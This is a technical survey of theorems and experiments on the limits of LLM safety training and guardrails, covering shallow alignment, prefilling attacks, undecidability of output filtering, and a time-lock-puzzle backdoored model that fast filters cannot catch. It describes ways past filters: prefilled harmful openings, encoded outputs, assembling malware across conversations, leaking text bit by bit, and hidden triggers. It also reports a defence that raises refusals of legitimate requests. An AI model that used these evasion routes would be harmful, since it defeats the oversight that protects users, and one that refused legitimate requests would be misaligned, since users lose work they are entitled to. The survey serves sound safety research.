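If a third of the possible answers are harmful, a randomly chosen point gives them about a third of the probability. With a threshold of, for example, 1%, nearly every point therefore lies in the harmful zone, and only strong concentration keeps a model out of it. If $1 - \Phi(a)$ is one in a million and $G = 1{,}000$, the adversary succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. If $G$ is instead one million, the lower bound on the adversary's success rate is zero, which gives no information.

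The paper's heading for the theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", seems too strong because the result depends so much on $G$. Safety training aims to concentrate models in the safe zone, and with very many possible answers even modest concentration can make $G$ enormous. Su and colleagues say that the result holds as long as training does not concentrate models in an extremely safe area, but they do not measure $G$ for any real model. The probability refers to a random draw from the models that training might produce, so it isn't a success rate against one particular model.

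The theorem assumes that harmful answers survive safety training, so it does not prove that they do. This assumption is sound for KL-regularised training, because the optimal model can still produce any answer the reference model can. Su and colleagues also cite experiments that drew harmful answers from aligned models of the time. The theorem's assumption that an adversary can move the model's probabilities freely is harder to justify. A real attacker chooses words, and there may be no wording that moves the probabilities far enough in the right direction.

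### Changing what the penalty refers to

Su and colleagues blame part of the problem on the KL penalty, because it holds the tuned model close to a reference that still answers harmful requests. In their alternative, E-RLHF, the reference model answers a safer version of each harmful prompt. The penalty becomes

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_s)\bigr),$$

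where $x_s$ is the original prompt with a line in front that asks for a reply in keeping with ethical standards. Harmless prompts keep the usual penalty.

The optimum now reweights the reference's answers to the prompt $x_s$. In the earlier example with $\Delta/\beta = 10$, suppose the added line lowers the reference's disallowed mass from 0.3 to 0.01. The tuned model's disallowed mass then falls from one output in 51,000 to about one in 2.2 million.

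They tested the idea with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on human preferences without a separate reward model. HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests. The first two rows show the average success rate over eleven kinds of test, including simply asking. MT-Bench scores helpfulness out of 10.

| Measure | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with the changed penalty |
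|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| Harmful answers, AdvBench | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| Helpfulness, MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

On HarmBench the change helped in all eleven kinds of test. On AdvBench it helped in nine and made no difference in two. Adding the safety line to every prompt, including harmless ones, made the model less safe. The change improved safety without extra training, but the modified model still failed more than a third of the HarmBench tests. All the tests took the most likely token at each step, so they don't measure how much probability remained on disallowed output.

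### Safety in the first few words

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering the probability of just one of its tokens. If training lowers the first token's probability to one in a million and the rest of the answer then has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of one in two million. Anything that gets the model past the first token raises the probability of completing the answer to 0.5.

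Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, two small models of that period. Using 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers, they measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained models' next-token distributions at each token of the answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

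The opening words of an answer strongly affected whether it was harmful. Both safety-trained models began with a stock refusal phrase on more than 96% of the instructions. The pretrained Llama model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when its answer began with a refusal phrase. The safety-trained Llama model gave no harmful answers when asked plainly, but when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, it continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens, in 57.0%.

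### Why the change stops early

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a proof that this is what the training objective calls for. Let a function give every complete output a harm score between 0 and 1. After the first $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\text{harm} \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t],$$

averaged over the ways in which the model might continue. The harm information at position $t$ is the average squared change that the token there makes:

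$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\bigr].$$

Summed over all positions, the harm information equals the variance of the harm score. For example, suppose that 30% of a model's answers are harmful, so the variance is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. If the first token lowers the expected harm to 0 with probability 2/3 and raises it to 0.9 with probability 1/3, its harm information is 0.18, which is 86% of the total.

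Training lowers expected harm by following its gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model reduce harm fastest. Young shows that each position contributes to the gradient only to the extent that the choice of token there correlates with expected harm. The harm horizon is the smallest $k$ for which the first $k$ tokens fully determine the harm score, and positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient. For a weak harm penalty and a simplified model, the KL divergence at each position is at most proportional to that position's harm information.

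The tilting formula leads to the same conclusion without gradients, because equally rewarded outputs keep their relative probabilities. Once all continuations of a partial answer have the same reward, the optimal model continues it exactly as the reference model would. Better optimisation of the same objective would not help, because shallow training is already optimal for it.

How far this explains real models depends on how early in an answer its harmfulness is determined. A long answer may begin innocently and turn harmful late. Young also treats harm as a known function, but in practice a fallible reward model estimates it. He reports no experiments. The theorem covers only answers that the model itself produces during training, so it does not determine how the model would continue a harmful answer if it never started one then.

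A network uses the same weights at every position, so training aimed at the first token also changes the predictions for later ones. Young shows that such changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with expected harm. A model can therefore show a large KL divergence late in an answer without having learned to recover there, so testers have to measure recovery directly.

Qi and colleagues had suggested another cause, which may operate alongside the horizon. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening in training, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

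### Attempts to go deeper

The obvious remedy is to train on the missing cases. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of harmful answers that break off into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. When its answer was started with 40 tokens of a harmful one, the fine-tuned model continued harmfully in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general usefulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

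Young formalises this remedy by adding a penalty for failing to recover. Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum is another exponential tilt, which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery at each position. If the reference model would recover 0.1% of the time, a shift of 5 raises that to 13%, and a shift of 11.5 raises it to 99%. A finite penalty never makes recovery certain, and the KL divergence grows as recovery becomes more reliable.

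This training also often fails once much of a harmful answer is already written. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B with 500 tokens of a harmful answer already in place. The unmodified model refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases on each of four benchmarks, while a version with the deeper training refused in 47% to 61%. They conclude that such training moves the point of failure further into the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

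Their own method doesn't change the model's weights. It checks the answer while the model is writing it. At intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. In one version, the model then writes a short trial continuation, and the system stops the answer if that continuation is a refusal. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. In the other version, the system applies a linear probe to the activations at the marker. This version stopped nearly all harmful answers in every open model tested, up to 2,500 tokens into the answer.

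The probe's success suggests that these models represent the harmfulness of their own text even while they continue it. Despite its name, Any-Depth Alignment doesn't deepen the training. It uses the probe as a guardrail and leaves the model's own probability of producing disallowed text unchanged. The probe's validation accuracy of above 99.5% is impressive for a single check, but someone could still search for text that it misclassifies.

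Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span determines the answer and try to control that span. Their model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, training rewards the model when the decision is correct and a reply follows.

They compared the model before and after this training under the same instructions. The per-token KL divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The harm-horizon result predicts this pattern for a reward that depends only on the decision, since almost nothing in the reply that follows can change the reward. Training has moved and lengthened the decisive span, but the text after it is still close to what the model would have written before.

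With this reward, the average share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of multi-turn tests rose from 59.9% to 90.4%, though it reached only 58.5% on the set that people wrote by hand. Refusals of legitimate requests also rose, from 30.0% to 54.4% on one benchmark and from 10.0% to 20.4% on another. The attacks were fixed scripts, so the results do not cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

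### Measuring what remains

Ordinary safety tests draw one answer per prompt, so they miss most rare outputs. In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers to the 330 instructions under normal settings. When the test drew many samples under varied settings, the rate of harmful answers was 54.9%. Training on the recovery examples lowered that rate to 11.3%.

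Checking for disallowed outputs by sampling becomes impractical as they get rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a single prompt's probability of producing disallowed output is below one in a million, a person or program must judge about three million samples and find no violations.

A more efficient approach is to search the model's probabilities for disallowed answers. The "jailbreak oracle" study of June 2025 tests whether a model can give a disallowed answer to a particular prompt with a probability above a chosen threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, the detection rate rose from 12.5% to 31.25% as the search included less likely outputs, so a search limited to the more likely outputs would have missed three-fifths of the failures the wider search found.

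If such a search finds a disallowed output, the evidence is firm, because we have both the output and its probability. Finding none is weaker evidence unless the search was exhaustive, which is rarely possible because the number of candidate answers multiplies with every token. Searching for individual outputs can also understate the total probability of disallowed content. For example, a million different disallowed answers, each with a probability of one in 100 million, make up 1% of all replies, but a search for single outputs with a probability above one in a million would find none of them.

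## Can any guardrail separate disallowed from permitted output without error?

A guardrail can separate disallowed from permitted output without error if a program can check whether a text breaks the policy, as it can for a list of banned phrases. If the policy depends on what a text would do when run as a program, no guardrail can do this for a model that can write any text of any length. The proof is short and sound, but it puts no limit on how rare the errors can be. Three other impossibility arguments published since 2023 are narrower, and one of them does not establish its conclusion.

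### What decidability means

A policy divides all possible texts into forbidden and permitted ones. The policy is decidable if a single algorithm, given any text, always stops and correctly classifies it as forbidden or permitted. The algorithm may use as much time and memory as it needs. For example, "Forbid every text longer than 100 words" is decidable because a program can count the words.

Some precisely defined questions are undecidable. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Suppose a program $H$ could answer correctly for every program that receives its own text as input. Someone could then write a program $D$ that reads a program's text, runs $H$ on it, and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts: $D$ runs forever if $H$ answers "finishes", and stops if $H$ answers "runs forever". When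 $D$ receives its own text, either answer from $H$ about $D$ is wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it never will. A program still running after a billion steps might stop at the next one or run forever.

### The theorem and its proof

Amer and colleagues treat a language model as a program that turns a prompt and a seed (a string that fixes the random choices) into an output. They call the model full if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed. A guardrail is any program that reads the prompt and the output, always stops, and either blocks the output or passes it. They prove that a full model has an error-free guardrail if and only if the policy is decidable.

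If the policy is decidable, the guardrail can simply run the deciding algorithm on each output. For the other direction, suppose that someone has an exact guardrail. The following steps then decide the policy for any text $w$:

1. Run the model on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs $w$. The search must end, because the model is full.
2. Give the guardrail that prompt together with $w$.
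3. If the guardrail blocks $w$, the text is forbidden. If it passes $w$, the text is permitted.

The answer is always right, because an exact guardrail makes no mistakes on anything the model can output. An exact guardrail for an undecidable policy would therefore provide a way to decide that policy, which is impossible. The search in step 1 could take longer than the age of the universe, but decidability does not depend on running time.

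A guardrail for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and get an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible. So a guardrail that blocks everything forbidden must block infinitely many permitted texts, and one that passes everything permitted must pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

Using a language model as the guardrail doesn't help, since a language model is also a program. Adding randomness doesn't help either. Amer and colleagues prove that for any randomised guardrail that always stops, some output gets the wrong verdict at least half the time.

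If a policy forbids infinitely many texts, no algorithm can determine, for every possible guardrail, whether the guardrail's code blocks all of those texts. This is true even when the policy is just a list of banned phrases, though people can still prove that particular guardrails block everything the policy forbids.

Because of the softmax, a model with no length limit and unmodified sampling is full in exact arithmetic, meaning it could produce any finite text, with or without KL-regularised training. Deployed systems limit length, so the theorem does not apply to them. However, the argument does not require fullness, only that the model can write a particular family of hard cases.

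### Banned phrases and harmful programs

A banned-phrase list is among the easiest policies to check. A simple machine can detect any listed phrase by reading the text once, taking one step per character. It can also account for some context, such as by banning a word unless a certain other word follows it.

Suppose a policy forbids a model from outputting any program that deletes the user's files. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that first does nothing but run $P$, then deletes the files if $P$ finishes. Then $Q$ is forbidden exactly when $P$ finishes. An algorithm that could decide the policy for every such $Q$ would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so the policy is undecidable.

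Redefining the harm doesn't avoid the problem. A version of Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, rules out an error-free guardrail for every policy that judges programs only by their actions, provided that the policy forbids some programs and permits others. Restricting the programs can help. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a program deletes files within its first million steps by running it for that many steps. Amer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can forbid exactly the false statements of ordinary arithmetic, although one can for arithmetic that has only addition.

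Amer and colleagues prove undecidability for a recipient who carries out any program encoded in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No human reader can do this, so the proof does not cover text that leads a person to do harm, and they say they have no theorem about persuasion. A more basic difficulty with a policy such as "no serious help with building a weapon" is that a guardrail has no definite set to match until someone specifies which texts count as serious help.

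### How much the theorem leaves possible

If every output has a maximum length, there are finitely many possible outputs, so a list of the forbidden ones is enough for an exact guardrail. That list could be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ sequences of 1,000 tokens.

An exact guardrail can exist without anyone knowing how to build it. If nobody can work out whether a particular text is permitted, either "always block" or "always pass" is still an exact guardrail for that text, but we don't know which. For an undecidable policy, no algorithm can take a length limit and return an exact guardrail for texts up to that length, because anyone could then decide whether a text is permitted by running the guardrail for its length. Results from cryptography address the separate question of whether an exact guardrail for a bounded system could run with a practical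 amount of computation.

The theorem also places no lower bound on average error. Amer and colleagues show this by constructing a guardrail from a finite set of texts that accounts for more than 99.9999% of what the model produces in ordinary use. The guardrail passes the permitted texts in the set and blocks everything else, so it never misses a forbidden output and blocks a permitted one less than once in a million outputs. But someone has to classify every text in the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can do so for every possible set.

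Exact enforcement is also possible later, when a program runs. If the policy lists the harmful actions, such as deleting a file in a protected folder, a monitor can compare each action with the list before it happens and stop the program if there is a match. This blocks every violation and nothing else, even though no guardrail could have predicted from the program's text what it would do.

That guarantee requires the monitor to see every action and be able to stop each one. It also does not extend to policies on text. If a policy forbids giving someone a text with a certain meaning or effect, the monitor must judge the text before delivery, which is the original problem again. Whether developers should rely more on monitors is partly a policy choice.

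### Hidden meanings and assembled wholes

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied Rice's theorem to filters on model output in *LLM Censorship* (2023), three years before this theorem. They distinguish syntactic censorship, which checks the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which judges its content. Because real outputs have a length limit, they also looked for a result that would hold under one.

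The argument starts from the premise that a disguised text keeps its meaning for someone who can undo the disguise. If a tax-fraud guide is forbidden, so is an encrypted copy when the recipient has the key. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes and that the guardrail doesn't know which ones the user can reverse.

For any permitted text $a$ and any forbidden text $b$, some reversible transformation turns $b$ into $a$. The user might know this transformation and could then recover $b$ from $a$, so the guardrail must forbid $a$ too. The same reasoning applies to every text, so a semantic policy of this kind must forbid everything or permit everything.

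This is compatible with exact guardrails for bounded outputs, because Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden texts in advance, whereas Glukhov and colleagues let it depend on what the recipient can decode.

The proof is valid, but much of its strength comes from counting every conceivable key as one the user might hold. A key that turns one particular forbidden guide into a weather report must contain the guide or its equivalent, so a user who could write the key would gain little. A general cipher is the more realistic danger because it works on texts the user has never seen. Its output usually looks like nonsense, which a guardrail could block, though doing so would make the model somewhat less useful.

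Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models in 2023 often made mistakes when transforming text, though they expected access to code tools to fix this. Their bounded-length result also applies only to a guardrail that judges the output alone. An exchange classifier, like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' system, also sees the request and may find the instructions for disguising the output there. The undecidability result still applies to such a classifier if those instructions can be arbitrary programs.

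Their other argument applies even to a guardrail that makes no errors on individual outputs, because permitted outputs can be combined into something forbidden. For example, each function in a piece of malicious software may have ordinary uses, and a user could request the functions in separate conversations and then assemble them. A guardrail that checks one conversation at a time would have no forbidden text to block.

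Even if a guardrail permits only two different replies, each reply can carry one bit of information. A forbidden text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 replies if the model always gave the reply that matched the next bit. A guarantee about each output therefore ensures little about many outputs together, though an operator who monitored usage would have a good chance of noticing the leak.

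Assembling the parts also takes knowledge. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but a user learns nothing new from being given the alphabet. Glukhov and colleagues therefore want the risk judged case by case, and they recommend tools from computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring. They also consider allowing only inputs and outputs approved in advance. This would make the model something like a huge lookup table, and checking all the combinations could take an unreasonable amount of work.

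### Is Vassilev's theorem a proof or an analogy?

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), published in IEEE Security & Privacy, makes the broader claim that for any policy, some prompts evade it. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the article in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

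The argument adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms that a program could generate can prove every truth of arithmetic. Chaitin's version concerns the description length of a text, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Chaitin showed that, for a large enough $n$, a sound proof system cannot prove that any particular text has a description length greater than $n$, although all but finitely many texts do.

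To see why, suppose $n$ is a billion, and consider a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one showing that some text can only be output by a program longer than $n$ bits, then outputs that text. Writing down $n$ takes only about 30 bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length far below a billion bits. The search never succeeds, because if it did, this short program would output a text that no short program can output.

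The preprint, Vassilev (2025), gives the full proof. It applies Chaitin's argument to the set of prompts that a policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, and concludes that some true statements about these prompts' description lengths have no proof that a checker could verify. This part of the argument is valid, provided that the search program can list the blocked prompts.

The step from there to guardrails fails because a guardrail has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, and description length has no bearing on that. Every prompt in the argument also comes from a set that the policy blocks by definition, so the proof never produces a forbidden prompt that gets through.

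Every step of the proof also applies to a rule that blocks every prompt containing the letter q, because there are infinitely many such prompts and some have description lengths that no checker can verify. Yet a one-line program enforces this rule perfectly, so the proof cannot show that every guardrail can be evaded. As a claim about guardrails, the result is an analogy with Gödel's theorem.

The claim also needs to require that the guardrail be useful, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite and impossible to evade. The theorem Amer and colleagues proved includes such a condition and applies only to undecidable policies.

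Vassilev's main theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. Unlimited length makes the set of blocked prompts infinite, because adding a harmless opening to any blocked prompt produces a longer blocked prompt. The proof needs an infinite set because only finitely many prompts can have programs of $n$ bits or fewer, so an infinite set must contain a prompt with a description length greater than $n$ bits.

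A real model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Vassilev adds a version for finite prompts and splits it into two cases. In the first, programs of at most $n$ bits can output every blocked prompt. The statement about description length is then false for every blocked prompt, and the checker is right not to verify it. Vassilev counts this as satisfying a theorem about unverifiable truths, although the checker has not failed to verify any truth. The second case repeats the argument about description length and has the same gap. Computability alone could not rule out an exact guardrail here, because a finite set of prompts always has one in principle.

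His practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make exploits too expensive for attackers to find. His observation that language offers endless ways to disguise intent, together with the long record of successful attacks, is enough to support this advice.

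### The defence trilemma

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a defence cannot have all three of the following properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that small changes in the prompt lead to small changes in the rewritten prompt.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

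They treat prompts as points in a connected space, one without gaps. Each prompt has a danger score, which varies continuously across the space, and is safe if its score is below a threshold.

In the simplest case, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's position is its score, and the threshold is 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe, so by continuity it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the defence fails there.

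This failure may be harmless, because the prompt that gets through is exactly on the boundary. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a stronger version, in which a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting if $G > \ell(K+1)$. Here $G$ is the rate at which the danger score rises in some direction from the boundary, $\ell$ is an upper bound on the rate at which the score changes along the paths on which the defence moves prompts, and $K$ is an upper bound on the factor by which the defence stretches distances. Their rough estimates for Llama 3 8B under a hypothetical defence, $G = 5$, $\ell = 1$ and $K = 1$, satisfy the condition because $5 > 2$.

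They also simulated defences on a map of danger scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. The map had 82 measured cells, 66 of them unsafe. For one smooth defence, the theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. This was a weak test, because the defence moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores. Defences that could jump did far better, leaving no unsafe cells when they could move a prompt up to eight cells.

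A guardrail that refuses prompts makes this kind of jump. If two nearly identical prompts fall on either side of its threshold, it passes one to the model unchanged and refuses the other. In the line example, a defence that leaves every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and sends all others to 0 satisfies both remaining properties. Bhatt and colleagues give this example to show that the theorem needs continuity.

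The paper's introduction counts input classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as defences with the structure it studies. But its statement of scope excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters and systems that may reject a prompt. This exclusion is correct, and it covers most of what people call guardrails. A proof checker has verified the theorems, but it cannot verify that the assumptions describe a real defence.

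Another version of the result covers finite sets of prompts and does not assume continuity. In this version, a defence that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe must map at least two different prompts to the same prompt. This is not a drawback for a guardrail that gives every blocked request the same refusal.

Refusing avoids the trilemma, but the guardrail must still identify which prompts to refuse. The jumping defence in the line example works because it has the correct danger score for every prompt. Real guardrails have to estimate that score, and their errors come from the estimate.

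### What the theorems rule out

"Fully block" can mean zero misses on every prompt, a small error rate on ordinary traffic, a small error rate against someone searching for prompts that get past the guardrail, or a stated error rate with a statistical guarantee. The theorems mainly concern the first meaning.

| Result | What it rules out | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues | Reading 1 with no false blocks | The policy is undecidable and the model can produce every finite text |
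| Glukhov and colleagues | Reading 1, unless the guardrail blocks everything | The guardrail sees only the output, and the policy forbids anything the user might be able to decode into forbidden text |
| Vassilev | None of the four | The proof concerns description length |
| Bhatt and colleagues | Reading 1 for defences that rewrite prompts | The defence is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged |

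Even reading 1 is compatible with the decidability theorem if some false blocks are tolerable. The guardrail built from a finite set of labelled texts misses no disallowed output and rarely blocks permitted output in ordinary use. The theorem does rule out a general method for building such guardrails for an undecidable policy.

None of the results rules out readings 2 or 4, because none gives a minimum error rate on ordinary traffic. Reading 3 depends on how hard it is to find a prompt that gets through. Glukhov and colleagues come closest to addressing this. In their analysis, a user with a suitable encoding and a model that applies it perfectly could get past an output-only guardrail every time. But they don't establish how much skill or computing it would take to find an encoding that works against a particular system.

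## Can a guardrail weaker than the model it guards catch everything?

If a widely trusted cryptographic assumption holds, no guardrail that reads only prompts and runs far faster than its model can catch everything for every possible model. The limit comes from computing time, since a slow enough guardrail could catch the prompts that fast ones miss. The proof uses a model designed to defeat fast guardrails, so it doesn't settle whether a fast guardrail could be enough for an ordinary model.

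### Why guardrails are small

A guardrail has to check every exchange, including the great majority that break no rule, and users wait while it does. One that needed as much computation as the model would roughly double the total for each reply. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) explains that filters are also a cheap way to respond to new attacks found after release, because the company can block them without retraining the model.

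Ball, Gluch and colleagues study the resulting difference in computing power in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a July 2025 preprint. They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their example of a guardrail is Llama Guard 4, a Meta model with about 12 billion parameters (learned weights), which they describe as much smaller than models such as GPT-5.

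### What a fast program cannot tell apart

Two sources of text are computationally indistinguishable, for a given limit on running time, if no program within that limit can identify a text's source much more accurately than by guessing. A program's advantage is the difference between the rates at which it flags texts from the two sources. A program with more time might separate the two sources perfectly.

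Suppose a filter's advantage in separating disguised harmful prompts from ordinary ones is at most $\delta$. If the filter blocks a share $f$ of ordinary prompts, it blocks at most $f + \delta$ of the disguised ones, so it misses at least $1 - f - \delta$ of them. With $f = 1\%$ and $\delta = 0.1\%$, at least 98.9% of the disguised prompts get through. The filter can catch many more only by blocking many more ordinary prompts.

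The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Quanta Magazine compares such a puzzle to a box that nobody can open until a set time has passed. In the version that Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed in 1996, the solver squares a number many times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$ each time. Starting from 2 with $n = 77$, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Dividing 1,024 by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$ leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is $2^4 = 16$.

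Real puzzles use enormous primes so nobody else can find the factors. Extra processors don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers have relied on similar assumptions for decades. A large quantum computer would break this puzzle by finding the factors. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their main theorem can use those puzzles.

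### The theorem about prompt filters

Let $t$ be the number of steps a model takes to produce each token. The theorem states that there is some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 with the following property. For every language model $M$, every sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts and every suitably sparse set of harmful requests, there exist another model $M'$ and a way to disguise the requests such that:

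1. Given a disguised request, $M'$ answers almost exactly as $M$ would answer the plain request.
2. Given an ordinary prompt, $M'$ almost always behaves exactly as $M$ does.
3. No filter whose running time grows more slowly than $t^\varepsilon$ can separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones with more than a small advantage, which shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer.

The same $M'$ defeats every such filter, and anyone can write the disguised prompts without sharing a secret with the model. But $M'$ is a new model built for this purpose, so the theorem doesn't imply that $M$ itself has prompts that every fast filter would miss.

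The theorem also requires a very large gap in running time between the filter and the model. It is about growth rates and gives no value for $\varepsilon$, but if $\varepsilon$ were 1/2 and $t$ were a trillion steps, the limit $t^\varepsilon$ would be a million steps. A filter 100 times faster than the model would take ten billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. Ball and colleagues conclude in the published version that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it doesn't cover filters with running times between $t^\varepsilon$ and $t$.

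The theorem requires the source of ordinary prompts to have enough random variation to hide a puzzle. If the puzzle and its contents take 6,000 bits, and each word of an ordinary prompt offers six bits of choice, a disguised prompt needs at least 1,000 words. The theorem might therefore not apply to a service that accepts only short prompts.

In the formal version, the hidden message is also very short, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of the length of the puzzle's numbers. $M'$ compares the message with a stored list of harmful requests, so the message works more like an item number than a full request.

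### How the proof works

A program that writes ordinary prompts uses random bits to choose each token. Ball and colleagues devise a way to make those choices so that anyone who knows the program can later recover the bits from the text. The bits can't always be recovered from a single token. For example, if two random bits are used to choose a token with probability 3/4, three of the four bit patterns produce that token. Their method uses the leftover randomness, about 1.58 bits, to help choose later tokens, from which it can be recovered.

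The disguise replaces the random bits with a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted request that only the puzzle's solution can decrypt. To a fast program these look like random bits, so the prompt made from them looks ordinary. $M'$ recovers the bits from every prompt, solves the puzzle and tries to decrypt a request. If the decrypted request is on its list, $M'$ answers it. Otherwise, $M'$ answers the visible prompt as $M$ would.

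The third part of the theorem follows by contradiction. Suppose a fast filter could separate disguised prompts from ordinary ones. Someone could then turn a string of bits into a prompt and run the filter to learn whether the string was a puzzle or random. That would contradict the assumption about time-lock puzzles.

A filter with enough time could do everything $M'$ does and recognise every disguised request. The obstacle is therefore the filter's limited time, unlike undecidability, which no amount of time overcomes.

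### Filters on the output

$M'$ answers the hidden request in plain text, so an output filter that recognises harmful text could still block the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their second theorem is about harm that is hard to see in the text, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics.

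Here a score represents eventual harm, and neither the model nor the filter can look it up. For every model $M$ with enough variety in its output, every prompt and every such score, there exist another model $M'$ and another score such that the new score rates the outputs of $M'$ as harmful but almost always agrees with the old score on $M$'s outputs. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This is because $M'$ can use a shortcut to create a puzzle quickly, while the filter would have to solve it.

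The new score, a device for the proof, solves the puzzle hidden in the text and rates the text by the content inside. In the strongest version, solving the puzzle takes so long that no user could do it either. With an easier puzzle, users could extract the content, but so could a filter that did the same work. Ball and colleagues note this trade-off and conclude that an output filter fails when it has less computing power than whoever uses the output. The filter is still at a real disadvantage, since a user may spend weeks on one text while a filter has seconds.

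The result improves on Glukhov and colleagues' argument about encoded output in that the user doesn't need a key that the filter lacks. But an ordinary model would probably hide content only if asked, so a filter that also reads the prompt might catch the request.

### Filters that rewrite prompts

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that may edit a prompt. Their proof uses watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text that only someone with a secret key can detect. The attacker watermarks an ordinary-looking prompt, and $M'$ produces harmful output whenever it detects the watermark. If the watermark survives every edit that the filter may make, the filter has to reject the prompt or allow the harmful output. It cannot reliably reject watermarked prompts without also rejecting ordinary ones, because it cannot tell them apart without the key.

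The formal theorem requires the attacker and the model to share the secret key, which the informal statement in the main text leaves out. It also covers only edits that the watermark can survive, and no known watermark survives all edits. The theorem might therefore not apply to a filter that thoroughly rewrote each prompt, but such a filter could change what honest users meant.

### Do ordinary models behave like this?

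Gluch, a co-author of the theorem, taught it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 2026. The notes, *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), state explicitly that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model is open to attack. They describe $M'$ as a wrapper that someone builds around an honest model. Quanta Magazine's conclusion that the results should hold for any filter-based system, now or in future, is too strong.

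An ordinary model doesn't search every prompt for a hidden puzzle, so a user would have to explain in the prompt how to find and solve it. The proof depends on disguised prompts looking like ordinary ones to the filter, but these would not, because the filter could read the explanation.

Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models whose internals it cannot inspect. Such a filter would have to work for every model, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. This argument is good, and it supports their recommendation that auditors have access to a model's weights. Someone who tested $M'$ with ordinary prompts would almost never see it behave differently from $M$. A KL penalty measured on ordinary prompts could miss the difference too, although something would still have to cause training to produce $M'$.

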